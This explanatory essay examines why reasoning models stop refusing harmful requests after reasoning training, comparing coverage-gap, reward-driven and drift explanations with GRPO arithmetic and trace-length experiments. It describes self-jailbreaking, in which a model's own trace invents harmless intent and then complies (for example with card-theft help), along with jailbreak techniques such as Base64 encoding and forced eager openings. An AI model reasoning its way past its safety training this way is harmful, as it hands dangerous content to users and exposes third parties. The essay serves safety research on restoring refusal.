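# Why reasoning models stop refusing in long traces: missing safety coverage or refusal trained away

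## The problem and its two proposed explanations

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Well-known examples are OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. The extra reasoning brings large gains in mathematics, science and programming, but it can come with a loss of safety. Some models refuse a harmful request before reasoning training but show harmful compliance afterwards, meaning that they give the user the harmful content requested.

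In a harmless invented example of the pattern, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked garden shed, and the original model replies in one line that it cannot help with breaking in. Its developers then train it further on mathematics problems, with nothing about locks or crime in the data. Given the same request, the model now begins its trace by writing that entering without permission would be trespass. A few sentences later, it guesses that the user may have lost a key or be writing a story, though the user mentioned neither. It then plans a helpful reply, and its final answer explains how to open the lock.

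*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) documents real cases of this kind. A jailbreak is a prompt that someone writes to get round a model's safety training; in self-jailbreaking, the model's own trace has that effect without such a prompt. In one case, the request was for a way to steal customers' card details, and the trace included the assumption that the user was a security professional testing defences. On a benchmark of 313 harmful prompts, the starting models gave harmful answers less than 5 percent of the time, and their reasoning versions did so 60 to 95 percent of the time. Yet in more than 85 percent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. So a lost ability to recognise harm cannot be the main cause, and the failure must occur somewhere between recognising harm and refusing. Self-jailbreaking also doesn't require a very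 long trace, since Yong and Bach fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

### How developers build a reasoning model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has not been trained to refuse. Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses, and then reinforcement learning against a score that stands in for human preferences. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes this order as conventional. Safety training normally teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by including refusals among the SFT examples and rewarding them during reinforcement learning.

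Developers then train the model to reason using SFT on examples that contain long traces, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), or both. SFT is called distillation when another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the traces. In RLVR, the model trains on its own attempts, and an automatic check determines the reward.

DeepSeek's recipe for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, shows how RLVR works. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewards each attempt based on its layout and whether its final answer matches the known solution. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. The update makes attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. A KL penalty, which lowers the training objective as the model moves away from its starting distribution,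 usually limits these changes. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty kept R1-Zero close to its recent versions but only loosely tied to the original model.

Safety training does not always come before reasoning training. R1-Zero started directly from a base model, so it had no trained refusal to lose. R1 started from the same base model and went through SFT on a small set of traces, then RLVR, a second round of SFT and a final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek added a safety reward only in the last 400 of that final round's 1,700 steps. A model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts provided the reward, scoring both the trace and the answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open family of models, describes a simpler sequence for its reasoning variant: SFT, then training on pairs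 of better and worse responses, then RLVR.

Many open reasoning models never went through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, about 800,000 samples according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Alibaba trained its Qwen3 flagships in four stages and distilled the lightweight models from larger ones (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). If a distilled model like these stops refusing, its own reinforcement learning can't be the cause, though a teacher trained with reinforcement learning might pass on its behavior through the traces. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that safety weakened after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics traces alone. Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in models trained only with reinforcement learning too, namely UniReason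 and Nvidia's Nemotron models.

It also matters which model the reasoning training started from. A table in *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the starting model for each reasoning model. Of the six distilled R1 models, only the largest, at 70 billion parameters, started from a model with instruction and safety training. The other five started from base models. A low refusal rate in those five may endanger users, but it isn't evidence that reasoning training removed refusal behavior.

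### A gap in coverage, or a push away from refusing

The coverage gap explanation attributes the failure to what safety training leaves out. A language model chooses each token from a state, which consists of the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Safety training teaches refusal mostly in states where a harmful prompt has just ended and the response has not begun. A reasoning model decides whether to refuse hundreds or thousands of tokens into its analysis, after it has written down guesses about the user and half a plan. If no training example showed a refusal from such a state, the model never learned to refuse there. In that case, long traces exposed an existing gap, and reasoning training did not remove any refusal behavior.

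The trained-away refusal explanation is that the model would once have refused inside a trace, but the reward used in training made it stop. RLVR commonly uses an answer-only reward, which gives credit for correct answers and zero to attempts that are wrong or decline to answer. Whenever another attempt in the group succeeds, the attempt that declined scores below average, and the update makes declining less likely. A completion-heavy reward, which also gives credit for reaching a final answer or continuing to work, whether or not the result is correct, would discourage declining even more.

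Mathematics problems rarely give a model reason to refuse on grounds of harm. The reward instead directly discourages abstention, which means declining to answer because the known facts do not settle the question. The trained-away explanation therefore holds only if this effect spreads from abstention to refusal, and only experiments can show whether it does. A rival to both explanations is general drift, the loss of refusal as a side effect of any large change to the weights, whatever the training rewarded.

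The cause is still an open question. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found that several recent open models produced unsafe output more often with reasoning. They consider it plausible that completing the task and refusing are in tension, but say this is "not an identified causal mechanism" in the models they tested.

### Two early guesses about R1

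In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, released a month after R1, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested R1 and R1-70b, the version that DeepSeek distilled into Meta's Llama 3.3. They compared these with Llama 3.3 itself, DeepSeek-V3 (R1's non-reasoning sibling) and OpenAI's o3-mini. They suggested two possible causes: R1 had received too little safety-specific training, and fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs had damaged Llama's existing safety training.

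Neither guess matches the two explanations exactly. "Too little safety training" overlaps with the coverage gap, but the gap depends on where safety training is applied rather than how much of it there is. A developer could double the number of refusal examples and still leave every long trace uncovered. DeepSeek's safety reward did score R1's traces, so the gap cannot be total for R1. The guess about Llama resembles trained-away refusal, since existing safety behavior got worse. But R1-70b was trained with SFT alone, without any reward, and the earlier work that Zhou and colleagues cite here concerns ordinary fine-tuning, so their guess is much closer to general drift. Neither guess includes the idea that a reward for answering reduced refusal.

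Llama is the only model for which their measurements show a loss of safety after reasoning training. R1-70b was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four benchmarks of harmful requests. On the broadest, 46.0 percent of its responses were safe, compared with 52.9 percent for Llama 3.3. R1 was safer than DeepSeek-V3 on that benchmark (51.6 against 38.8 percent) but did worse on cyberattack and code-execution tasks. DeepSeek built R1 from the base model, not from V3, so comparing the two doesn't show how training changed R1's safety.

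Zhou and colleagues also read R1's traces under jailbreak prompts. In some traces R1 never mentioned safety, in some it accepted the prompt's disguise, and in some it named the risk early but worked through the request anyway. Reading traces will not settle which explanation is right, because a model could show the last pattern either if it never learned to move from analysis to refusal or if training had discouraged that move.

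### Older versions of both ideas

Both explanations build on ideas that predate reasoning models. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked why jailbreak prompts worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and distinguished two failures of safety training.

They called one of them mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model gains abilities in areas where it never learned to refuse. Their clearest example is Base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could follow instructions in Base64, and it gave harmful answers to encoded requests. The coverage gap explanation applies the same idea to unfamiliar text that comes from the model's own trace instead of from an attacker.

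The other failure was competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, an attacker might tell the model to begin its reply with an eager phrase, which makes a refusal very unlikely to follow. When Wei and colleagues replaced the eager phrase with "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful content. The idea that refusal is trained away derives more loosely from this failure. In *Jailbroken*, the objectives conflict when a trained model receives a prompt, whereas in the newer account, training for one objective has already weakened the other. Wei and colleagues' warning about scale still applies to both. They argued that making a model bigger will not resolve competing objectives, because the fault lies in what training optimizes, and that it may widen the generalization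 mismatch unless safety training also broadens.

The coverage-gap explanation takes most of its mechanism from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Qi, Panda and colleagues compared safety-trained Llama-2 and Gemma models with their base versions, token by token, along harmful answers, and found that the models differed mainly in the first few tokens. Forcing the base version of Llama-2 7B to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. When the researchers instead wrote the start of a harmful answer for a safety-trained model, the model continued it more often as that start grew longer, from almost never to over half the time.

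Their explanation is that people who write SFT examples don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning rarely covers this case either, because it scores the model's own responses, and once those reliably open with a refusal, the model almost never starts a harmful answer that training could penalize.

It is less certain how well this transfers to reasoning traces. Qi and colleagues studied models without traces, and the text before the decision was itself a harmful answer, whereas a trace can be a careful discussion that includes the words "this is illegal". Later work has not resolved this uncertainty. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one at positions 20 to 100 of a response, but the measurement stops at position 128, and traces can run to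 thousands of tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity separates harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the response gets longer, when measured at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. This agrees with Yong and Bach's finding that models still recognize harm.

Shallow safety training is also easier for later training to damage. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples and found that its predictions changed most for the opening tokens. After six update steps, the rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. Refusal that depends on a few opening tokens is missing later in the output and easy to overwrite. Evidence that a model's safety training was shallow therefore does not favour the coverage gap over damage from later training.

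Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, asked why refusal training fails on unfamiliar inputs and proposed a remedy called Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on plain refusals and attacked it with kinds of jailbreak that were missing from the training data. The attacks often succeeded against the model's default answer, but when the researchers drew 128 answers and kept the best, the success rate fell by 60 percent on average. They conclude that the model has the relevant knowledge, and that training on bare refusals teaches it a shortcut, linking "I'm sorry" to the surface features of familiar harmful requests. However, a refusal that turns up in only 2 percent of samples will appear at least once in 128 draws about 92 percent of the time, so the test shows that refusal is still possible but not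 that it is likely. The result still suggests that a model can have a coverage gap even when it has all the knowledge it needs.

### Why the diagnosis matters

If safety coverage is missing, the remedy is to add training data in which harmful prompts are followed by long traces that end in refusal. Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain, which they describe as the first safety dataset in this form, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists several others, including the small and heavily filtered STAR-1. If refusal has been trained away, the remedy is to change the reward, for instance to a neutral one, which on average favours neither answering nor declining. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) makes a more extensive change to the reward, though its purpose is to reduce refusals of harmless requests. Its rewards encourage a model to explore unsafe ideas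 in one part of its reasoning and return to a safe answer in another.

These repairs have drawbacks. *Safety for Whom?* reports that DirectRefusal, which fine-tunes models on short template refusals, restores refusal but can substantially impair reasoning. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models refuse more harmless requests after DirectRefusal or STAR-1 than before.

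A developer who gets the cause wrong may accept these drawbacks for little benefit. If the reward is at fault and the developer adds safety traces before the next round of RLVR, training with the same reward will continue to weaken what the model learned from those traces. If the fault is coverage and the developer redesigns the reward for mathematics problems, the training data will still contain no harmful prompts paired with long traces.

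## What each explanation predicts

A test can distinguish the explanations only where each one rules out some result. Under the coverage gap, refusal depends on the state in which the model decides whether to refuse. Under trained-away refusal, it depends on which behavior training rewarded, and under general drift, it depends on how far training moved the weights. The predictions of trained-away refusal are the hardest to derive because they depend on how reinforcement learning turns rewards into updates.

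### How GRPO scores a response

The scoring rule in DeepSeek's recipe for R1-Zero belongs to an algorithm called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). In symbols, a response's score, or advantage, is

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, meaning all the responses to the same prompt. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, write out the full objective. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. A clipping rule removes the benefit of changing that ratio by more than a set margin, and the objective then subtracts the KL penalty, multiplied by a weight β.

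GRPO changes a response's probability based only on how its reward compares with the rest of its group, so whether an abstention becomes more or less likely depends on the rewards of the other responses.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a mathematics problem. Four are correct, three are wrong, and one abstains, saying that the problem leaves out a number it would need. An answer-only reward gives 1 to the correct answers and 0 to everything else. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1, while each wrong answer and the abstention have an advantage of −1. The advantages of the seven attempts sum to +1, so attempting does better on average than abstaining, and the update moves probability from abstaining to attempting.

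The table shows how the balance differs between the answer-only reward, a reward that gives 0.5 for abstaining, and a completion-heavy reward that adds 0.2 for any final answer, right or wrong.

| Reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Credit of 0.5 for abstaining | +0.94 | −1.21 | −0.13 |
| Completion-heavy | +0.99 | −0.90 | −1.28 |

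Half credit still discourages abstention slightly, because the seven attempts earned 0.57 on average. On a harder problem, with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the same half credit gives the abstention an advantage of +0.44. So whether a given reward for abstaining is neutral depends on how often the model succeeds.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) frames this as a comparison between a response that always gets reward b and an attempt that gets reward r with probability p. Every group that contains both favours the attempt when pr is larger than b, and the certain reward when b is larger. They tested the rule on grade-school mathematics with a small Qwen model that got 70 percent of its answers right. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and negative for a wrong answer. The rule predicted that the model would switch from answering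 to abstaining at a penalty of 2.34. After training with a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1 percent of new problems in one run and 3 percent in another. After training with four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99 percent, including every problem that it had solved in all eight tries before training.

A run just above the turning point is more relevant to reasoning models. The penalty should have favoured abstaining, but the model answered 94 percent of the problems because training raised its accuracy until answering had the higher expected reward. Similarly, a credit for abstaining that is neutral at the start of RLVR will favour answering once the model improves, unless the developer raises the credit too.

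Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division by σ. The division never changes the sign of an advantage within a group, but it changes how much each group counts relative to the others, so a reward that balances without it may not balance with it. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) work out an extreme case in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. When one response in a group of G answers and the rest abstain, the size of that answer's advantage is √(G − 1), whatever the size of the designed penalty. A penalty meant to make the model answer only when it is at least 82 percent likely to be right then works like one with a threshold of 50 percent.

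The same arithmetic applies to a lone abstention among seven wrong answers. Under an answer-only reward, all eight responses earn 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Under a completion-heavy reward, the abstention's advantage is −2.65 whether the bonus for finishing is 0.2 or 0.002. Of the two, only the completion-heavy reward penalizes declining on problems the model cannot solve, where declining is most often appropriate. If refusal is being trained away, even a very small bonus for finishing could weaken it considerably.

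### Groups that contain no refusal

A group that contains no abstention or refusal gives no direct signal about either. For the variant without division by σ, Bottman and Oblomkov derive that the expected push on a choice between two kinds of response is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability of one of them. This factor is 0.25 when the model abstains half the time and about 0.01 when it abstains 1 percent of the time. At 1 percent, only about one in thirteen groups of eight responses contains an abstention.

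Refusals on grounds of harm are even rarer in mathematics training, so training directly penalizes almost only abstention and other ways of giving up. This pressure should also fade on its own, because as abstentions become rarer, fewer groups contain one to penalize.

Refusal can become less likely even when training gives no direct signal about it. Probabilities add up to one, so when training raises the probability of responses the model sampled, it can lower the probability of those it never sampled. Bottman and Oblomkov mention this as a known effect of GRPO.

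The KL penalty doesn't reliably protect refusal either. Che and colleagues analysed a model that first chooses whether to answer or abstain. They found that the penalty's pull back towards the starting model and the reward's pull share a factor, h(1 − h), which is close to zero once the model almost always makes the same choice. They studied a collapse towards abstaining, but the factor is equally small when a model almost never abstains. Training also computes the penalty on the training prompts, so if those are all mathematics problems, the objective does not penalise a change in how the model treats harmful requests.

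### When rewarding success changes safety

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when RLVR changes a model's safety. It treats each response to a prompt as following one of a finite number of paths, each with a fixed chance of success, g, and a fixed chance of being safe, s. Training maximizes average success minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over paths has moved from where it started.

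For a single prompt, multiplying each path's starting probability by w = exp(g/β) and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the exact best distribution. Paths that succeed more often gain probability, and they gain more when the penalty is weak.

The effect on safety follows in two steps. Let E stand for an average over the starting model's paths. After training, average safety is E[sw]/E[w], because each path now counts in proportion to its weight w. The definition of covariance gives E[sw] = E[s]E[w] + Cov(s, w), so subtracting the starting safety, E[s], leaves

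change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

Cho and colleagues' main-text theorem gives this only as an upper limit on the size of the change. Their proof establishes the equality, which is more useful because it also gives the direction of the change. Safety falls if the paths that succeed more often tend to be unsafe, rises if they tend to be safe, and stays the same if success and safety are uncorrelated.

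For example, a prompt might have two equally likely paths. The safe path never earns the reward (s = 1, g = 0), and the unsafe path earns it 60 percent of the time (s = 0, g = 0.6). With β = 0.5, the safe path has weight exp(0) = 1 and the unsafe path has weight exp(1.2) = 3.32. The safe path's new probability is 1/(1 + 3.32), so safety falls from 0.50 to about 0.23. The formula gives the same change, since the covariance of −0.58 divided by the average weight of 2.16 is −0.27.

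Here training reinforces the unsafe path even though the reward doesn't measure safety. It is enough that the checker rewards something the safe path doesn't produce. Under the trained-away explanation, refusal disappears because declining doesn't produce what the checker rewards.

### How far the theory reaches

Cho and colleagues also prove that safety does not change at all under the further assumption that g and s are statistically independent, which makes their covariance zero. They expect a well-designed reward to meet this condition, for example because it gives no reward outside the task it was built for. But the dispute is about whether success and safety are independent. Under an answer-only reward, a path that declines always has g = 0, so the covariance must be negative on any training prompt where declining is the only safe response and some other path receives the reward.

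When independence doesn't hold, they give a worst-case limit on the change, based on another measure of distance between the old and new distributions. In the two-path example, this limit is 0.54, but only 0.50 could be lost, so the limit doesn't rule out any possible loss.

Another difficulty is that β is 0.5 in the example, but DeepSeek used 0.001, and Cho and colleagues report using values no larger than that in their own training. At 0.001, two paths whose success rates differ by one percentage point differ in weight by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, so the theoretical optimum would put almost all probability on whichever path succeeds most often. Real training stops far short of that optimum, and Cho and colleagues stopped theirs early. The formula is therefore much better at describing which way the reward pushes a model than where a run will end.

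DeepSeek's practice of replacing the reference model every 400 steps weakens the penalty further. If training in the example reached its optimum and the developer then made the result the new reference, a second round would multiply the odds against the safe path by 3.32 again, lowering safety to 0.08.

The most serious limit of the theory is that it finds the best distribution over responses separately for each training prompt. A harmful request that never appears in training isn't part of the objective, so the objective doesn't favor any response to it. One could set g = 0 for every response to such a request, since a mathematics checker would never reward any of them. All the weights in the formula would then be equal and it would predict no change, but only because it treats each prompt as if the model had a separate set of parameters for it. A real model uses the same parameters for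 every prompt, so training on mathematics could reduce refusal of harmful requests or leave it unchanged. Cho and colleagues' finding that RLVR hardly changed harmfulness in the models they compared is therefore evidence about those models and doesn't confirm the theorem.

### From mathematics problems to harmful requests

Bottman and Oblomkov give an expression for what the covariance formula leaves out. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two choices' probabilities. To a first approximation, one training step changes the log-odds on any prompt, whether or not the model trained on it, by a sum over the prompts in the batch. Each term is the push that the batch prompt received times the inner product of two gradients, one for each prompt. This inner product measures how much a weight change that shifts the choice on one prompt also shifts it on the other.

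The trained-away explanation requires that discouraging abstention on mathematics problems also lowers refusal of harmful requests. This happens if the inner product between the two behaviors is positive. If it is zero, refusal doesn't change, and if it is negative, refusal rises.

Training a model on some prompts can strongly change its behavior on others. In one run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a coding model to judge whether programs were buggy, using only buggy programs. They rewarded the verdict "buggy" when the model backed it with a working counterexample. Before training, the model judged 80 percent of correct programs to be correct. After 30 steps, it judged none of them to be correct.

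Che and colleagues found a similar effect for abstention. They penalized wrong answers while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. On new questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering dropped from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. The model still knew the answers, since it was right 94 to 97 percent of the time when the researchers made it answer. When they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so learning from failures on hard questions had made the model abstain on easy ones. In their theory, a model with a separate parameter for each prompt does not start abstaining on easy questions in this way.

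Neither experiment tested harmful requests. In each, all the prompts had the same format and called for the same pair of responses, and the model's choice between them was fixed at the start of its output. A puzzle with a missing number has little in common with a request for help stealing card details, and a reasoning model may settle on a response to either only after hundreds of tokens. Tsvilodub and colleagues count refusing for safety reasons as one kind of abstention, which is a sensible way to classify behavior, but they did not test whether training on one kind affects another. A researcher could estimate the inner product before RLVR begins. A value near zero would be strong evidence against the explanation that refusal is trained away, at least in the early steps.

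### Loss without a cause in the reward

The general drift explanation doesn't require a link between abstention and refusal. Later training on anything else may disturb the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues described, because nothing in the new data reinforces it. Cho and colleagues start from the premise that fine-tuning often weakens safety even when the data are harmless, and in their comparison, SFT on reasoning traces raised the rate of harmful responses by about 25 percentage points. Ren and colleagues also saw safety weaken after SFT on mathematics traces, and neither study's SFT involved a reward.

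These results fit general drift, but they could also have a more specific cause. Worked solutions to mathematics problems nearly always end in an answer, so a model that learns to reproduce them could also learn to answer rather than decline, even without a reward for doing so. To distinguish this from drift, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on traces that all end in answers and another on a mixture that includes justified abstentions. If drift alone is the cause, both copies should show the same loss of refusal, provided their weights move equally far.

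*Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning aimed at safety increased refusal in high-risk areas for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. This is evidence against the strongest form of general drift, in which every large change to the weights erodes refusal. It is consistent with a weaker form, in which training erodes whatever behaviour it does not actively maintain, because the reward in that study directly reinforced refusal.

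Researchers can test the weaker form of the drift explanation only if they decide beforehand how to measure a "large" change. They could use the distance between the old and new weights, or the KL divergence between the two models on a fixed set of ordinary prompts. Without such a measure, they could attribute any loss of refusal to drift after the fact. Drift should also change behavior unrelated to refusal, such as keeping to a requested format, while an answer-only reward should mainly affect refusal.

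### Turning the explanations into comparisons

The most obvious comparison is between short and long traces. If safety training taught refusal only near the start of a response, refusal should be close to the starting model's level in short traces and drop as traces grow. The researcher has to set the length, because otherwise it may vary with how harmful the request is. The short traces also have to be well under 500 tokens, since Yong and Bach documented failures at that length, which is already well beyond the opening tokens that safety training covers best.

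Some models let the user switch thinking off, which moves the decision to refuse back to the start of the response. If the cause is a coverage gap, refusal should then return. If refusal was trained away, some of the loss should remain, but this prediction is weaker because the reward was applied to responses written with thinking on, and its effect may be concentrated there. A full recovery with thinking off therefore counts against general drift more than against trained-away refusal. The result also depends on whether the developer trained the model separately for use without thinking, since that training could have repaired refusal in that mode only.

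Researchers can compare the explanations more sharply by pasting the same partial trace into every checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from an RLVR run and measuring how often each goes on to refuse. Under the coverage gap, the refusal rate should not change across checkpoints. Later checkpoints comply more often only because their own traces lead them into unfamiliar states, and here the trace is fixed. Under trained-away refusal, the rate should fall, mostly while training groups still contain abstentions. Under general drift, it should keep falling for as long as the model keeps moving away from its starting point.

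A comparison of rewards must also use the same training problems. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that a reward for accuracy alone improved abstention, but about 60 percent of their training questions had no answer, and the reward counted abstaining on those questions as correct. Their result therefore does not show that such rewards are harmless in general. A reward for accuracy discourages declining only when the training data make declining score worse than answering, as ordinary mathematics problems do.

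The link from abstention to refusal is most informative when training makes a model abstain less. If refusal also falls at the same point in the same trace, the trained-away explanation has passed a test it could have failed. An increase in abstention is harder to interpret. A model that learns to stop and abstain late in a long trace may also have gained some of the missing safety coverage for refusing there, so a rise in refusal would fit both explanations. It would not fit general drift, which predicts that refusal falls whether abstention rises or falls.

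### How the causes can combine

Both explanations can be true at once. Safety training may not cover long traces, and the reward may then weaken whatever refusal remains. RLVR can also widen a coverage gap without discouraging refusal. If it lengthens the traces, the model makes more decisions in states that safety training never reached. Two runs with different rewards may therefore differ in harmful compliance only because one produced longer traces.

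A coverage gap can also hide the effect of a reward. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of the time at the start of a response but only 60 percent of the time deep in a trace, where its safety training was thin, and RLVR then lowers the log-odds of refusing by 2 in both places. Refusal at the start drops from 99 to 93 percent, which a small benchmark could miss. Deep in the trace, it drops from 60 to 17 percent. The finished model seems to fail only in long traces, as the coverage gap predicts, although the reward caused most of the failures there. General drift could produce the same pattern if it lowered the log-odds of refusing equally everywhere.

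A difference between short and long traces in a finished model thus shows where refusal is weak but not what weakened it. Researchers can learn more about the cause by measuring log-odds as well as percentages, and by also testing the model before RLVR. In this example, the earlier test would reveal both the 60 percent, which is due to the coverage gap, and the later drop of 2 in log-odds, which is due to the reward or drift.

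The table gives the predictions for each explanation acting alone.

| Comparison | Coverage gap | Trained-away refusal | General drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short against long traces, with the researcher setting the length | Refusal stays near the starting model's level in short traces and drops in long ones | Log-odds of refusing drop at every length | Log-odds of refusing drop at every length |
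| Thinking on against thinking off | Refusal returns with thinking off | Some loss probably remains with thinking off | Most of the loss remains with thinking off |
| Successive RL checkpoints, given the same partial trace | No change | Refusal falls while training groups contain abstentions, then levels off | Refusal falls as the model moves away from its starting point |
| Different rewards, with the same problems, trace lengths and amount of weight change | No difference | Most loss under a completion-heavy reward, less under an answer-only one, little or none under a neutral one | The same loss under every reward |
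| Transfer from abstention to refusal | Pushing abstention down leaves refusal unchanged at the same point in a trace | Pushing abstention down lowers refusal | Refusal falls whether abstention goes up or down |

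## Testing a finished model: does refusal fail only in long traces?

A researcher can check some of these predictions on a finished model without more training. The simplest check is to switch thinking off. The researcher can also change the length of the trace, restart the model from a chosen point in it, or measure the model's internal activity while it writes.

### Switching thinking off

Alibaba built a thinking switch into Qwen3, so the same weights can answer a harmful request with or without a trace. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four Qwen3 models in both settings and used GPT-4.1 to rate how harmful each response was. Turning thinking on increased harmful compliance in all four models, from 7.6 to 23.1 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 15.4 to 22.9 percent in the 4-billion-parameter model.

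The coverage gap predicts this direction, but other causes could produce it. Alibaba trained Qwen3 to work with thinking on or off, and this training may have strengthened refusal only when thinking is off. Thinking may also make harmful answers more detailed, which would raise the ratings even if the model refused just as often. Yan and colleagues also had no version of the models from before reasoning training, so the 7.6 percent could reflect either a full recovery of refusal or a remaining loss.

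Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, counted refusals, which avoids the problem with ratings. They drew 32 responses to each prompt in each mode and checked whether most were refusals. The majority stayed the same across modes for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. Where it changed, thinking mostly moved Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning towards complying with both harmful and harmless requests. It moved OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards refusing both.

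The exception, GPT-OSS, is informative because of how it was trained. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) reports that OpenAI used SFT to teach it to recall safety policies inside its trace, then used reinforcement learning with a judge that took safety into account. If missing safety coverage is why other models refuse less with thinking on, a model with safety training inside its traces should refuse at least as well with thinking on. GPT-OSS also shows that a model can go through reinforcement learning and still refuse after thinking. But OpenAI supplied both the coverage and a reward for safety, so we can't tell from this result which of them protected refusal.

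### Why long traces look worse than they are

Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe responses from their reasoning models tended to be longer than safe ones. This correlation is weak evidence that long traces cause unsafe responses, partly because they counted the tokens of the whole response, and a full set of harmful instructions is longer than a refusal.

Counting only the trace would not solve the problem, because models write more when a request is hard or ambiguous, and they may also comply more often with ambiguous requests, whatever the length of the trace. Suppose a researcher tests 100 clearly harmful prompts and 100 ambiguous ones. The model complies with 5 percent of the clear prompts and 50 percent of the ambiguous ones, and trace length has no effect on either figure. If 20 of the clear prompts and 80 of the ambiguous ones produce long traces, the model complies in 41 of the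 100 long traces (1 + 40) and in 14 of the 100 short ones (4 + 10). The rate is about three times as high in long traces only because more of them come from ambiguous prompts.

Comparing several traces for the same prompt removes this difference between prompts but leaves another bias. Planning an answer takes more text than deciding to refuse, so a trace may be long because the model is already planning to comply. The researcher therefore has to set the trace length to measure its effect on refusal.

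### Setting the length

Jiang and colleagues did this with the six distilled R1 models. In the first condition they inserted an empty trace, so the model had to answer at once. In the second they wrote a one-sentence trace for the model, to the effect that it could answer without much thought. In the third they kept the model from ending its trace until it had tried to stop ten times or reached 10,000 tokens, sometimes adding the word "Wait" where it had tried to stop. The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, rated safe on StrongReject, a benchmark of 310 requests that violate typical safety policies.

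| Model | Normal trace | Empty trace | One-sentence trace | Extended trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 19.2 | 95.2 | 71.2 | 31.0 |
| R1-7B | 36.4 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 42.2 |
| R1-8B | 46.6 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 61.3 |
| R1-14B | 42.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 73.2 |
| R1-32B | 50.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 76.4 |
| R1-70B | 55.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.9 |

All three changes made every model safer. They also did so on a set of 250 jailbreak prompts, although the extended traces gained only 1.6 to 12.4 points there.

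Part of the gain from the empty trace comes from the scoring. Llama-Guard judged the trace and the answer together, and an empty trace contains nothing unsafe. When Jiang and colleagues scored the two parts separately, 22.4 percent of the R1 family's normal StrongReject responses had an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer. Removing the trace would make all of these responses count as safe even if the answers stayed the same. But another 36.5 percent had an unsafe answer, and almost none did with an empty trace, so most of the reduction in harmful compliance must be real.

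The results for the empty and one-sentence traces fit the coverage gap well. They also count against general drift in R1-70B, which started from a model with safety training. Drift should have weakened refusal at every trace length, but R1-70B was almost perfectly safe when it answered immediately. The other five models started from base models without safety training, so they probably learned to refuse from R1's outputs or from refusals in the pretraining text.

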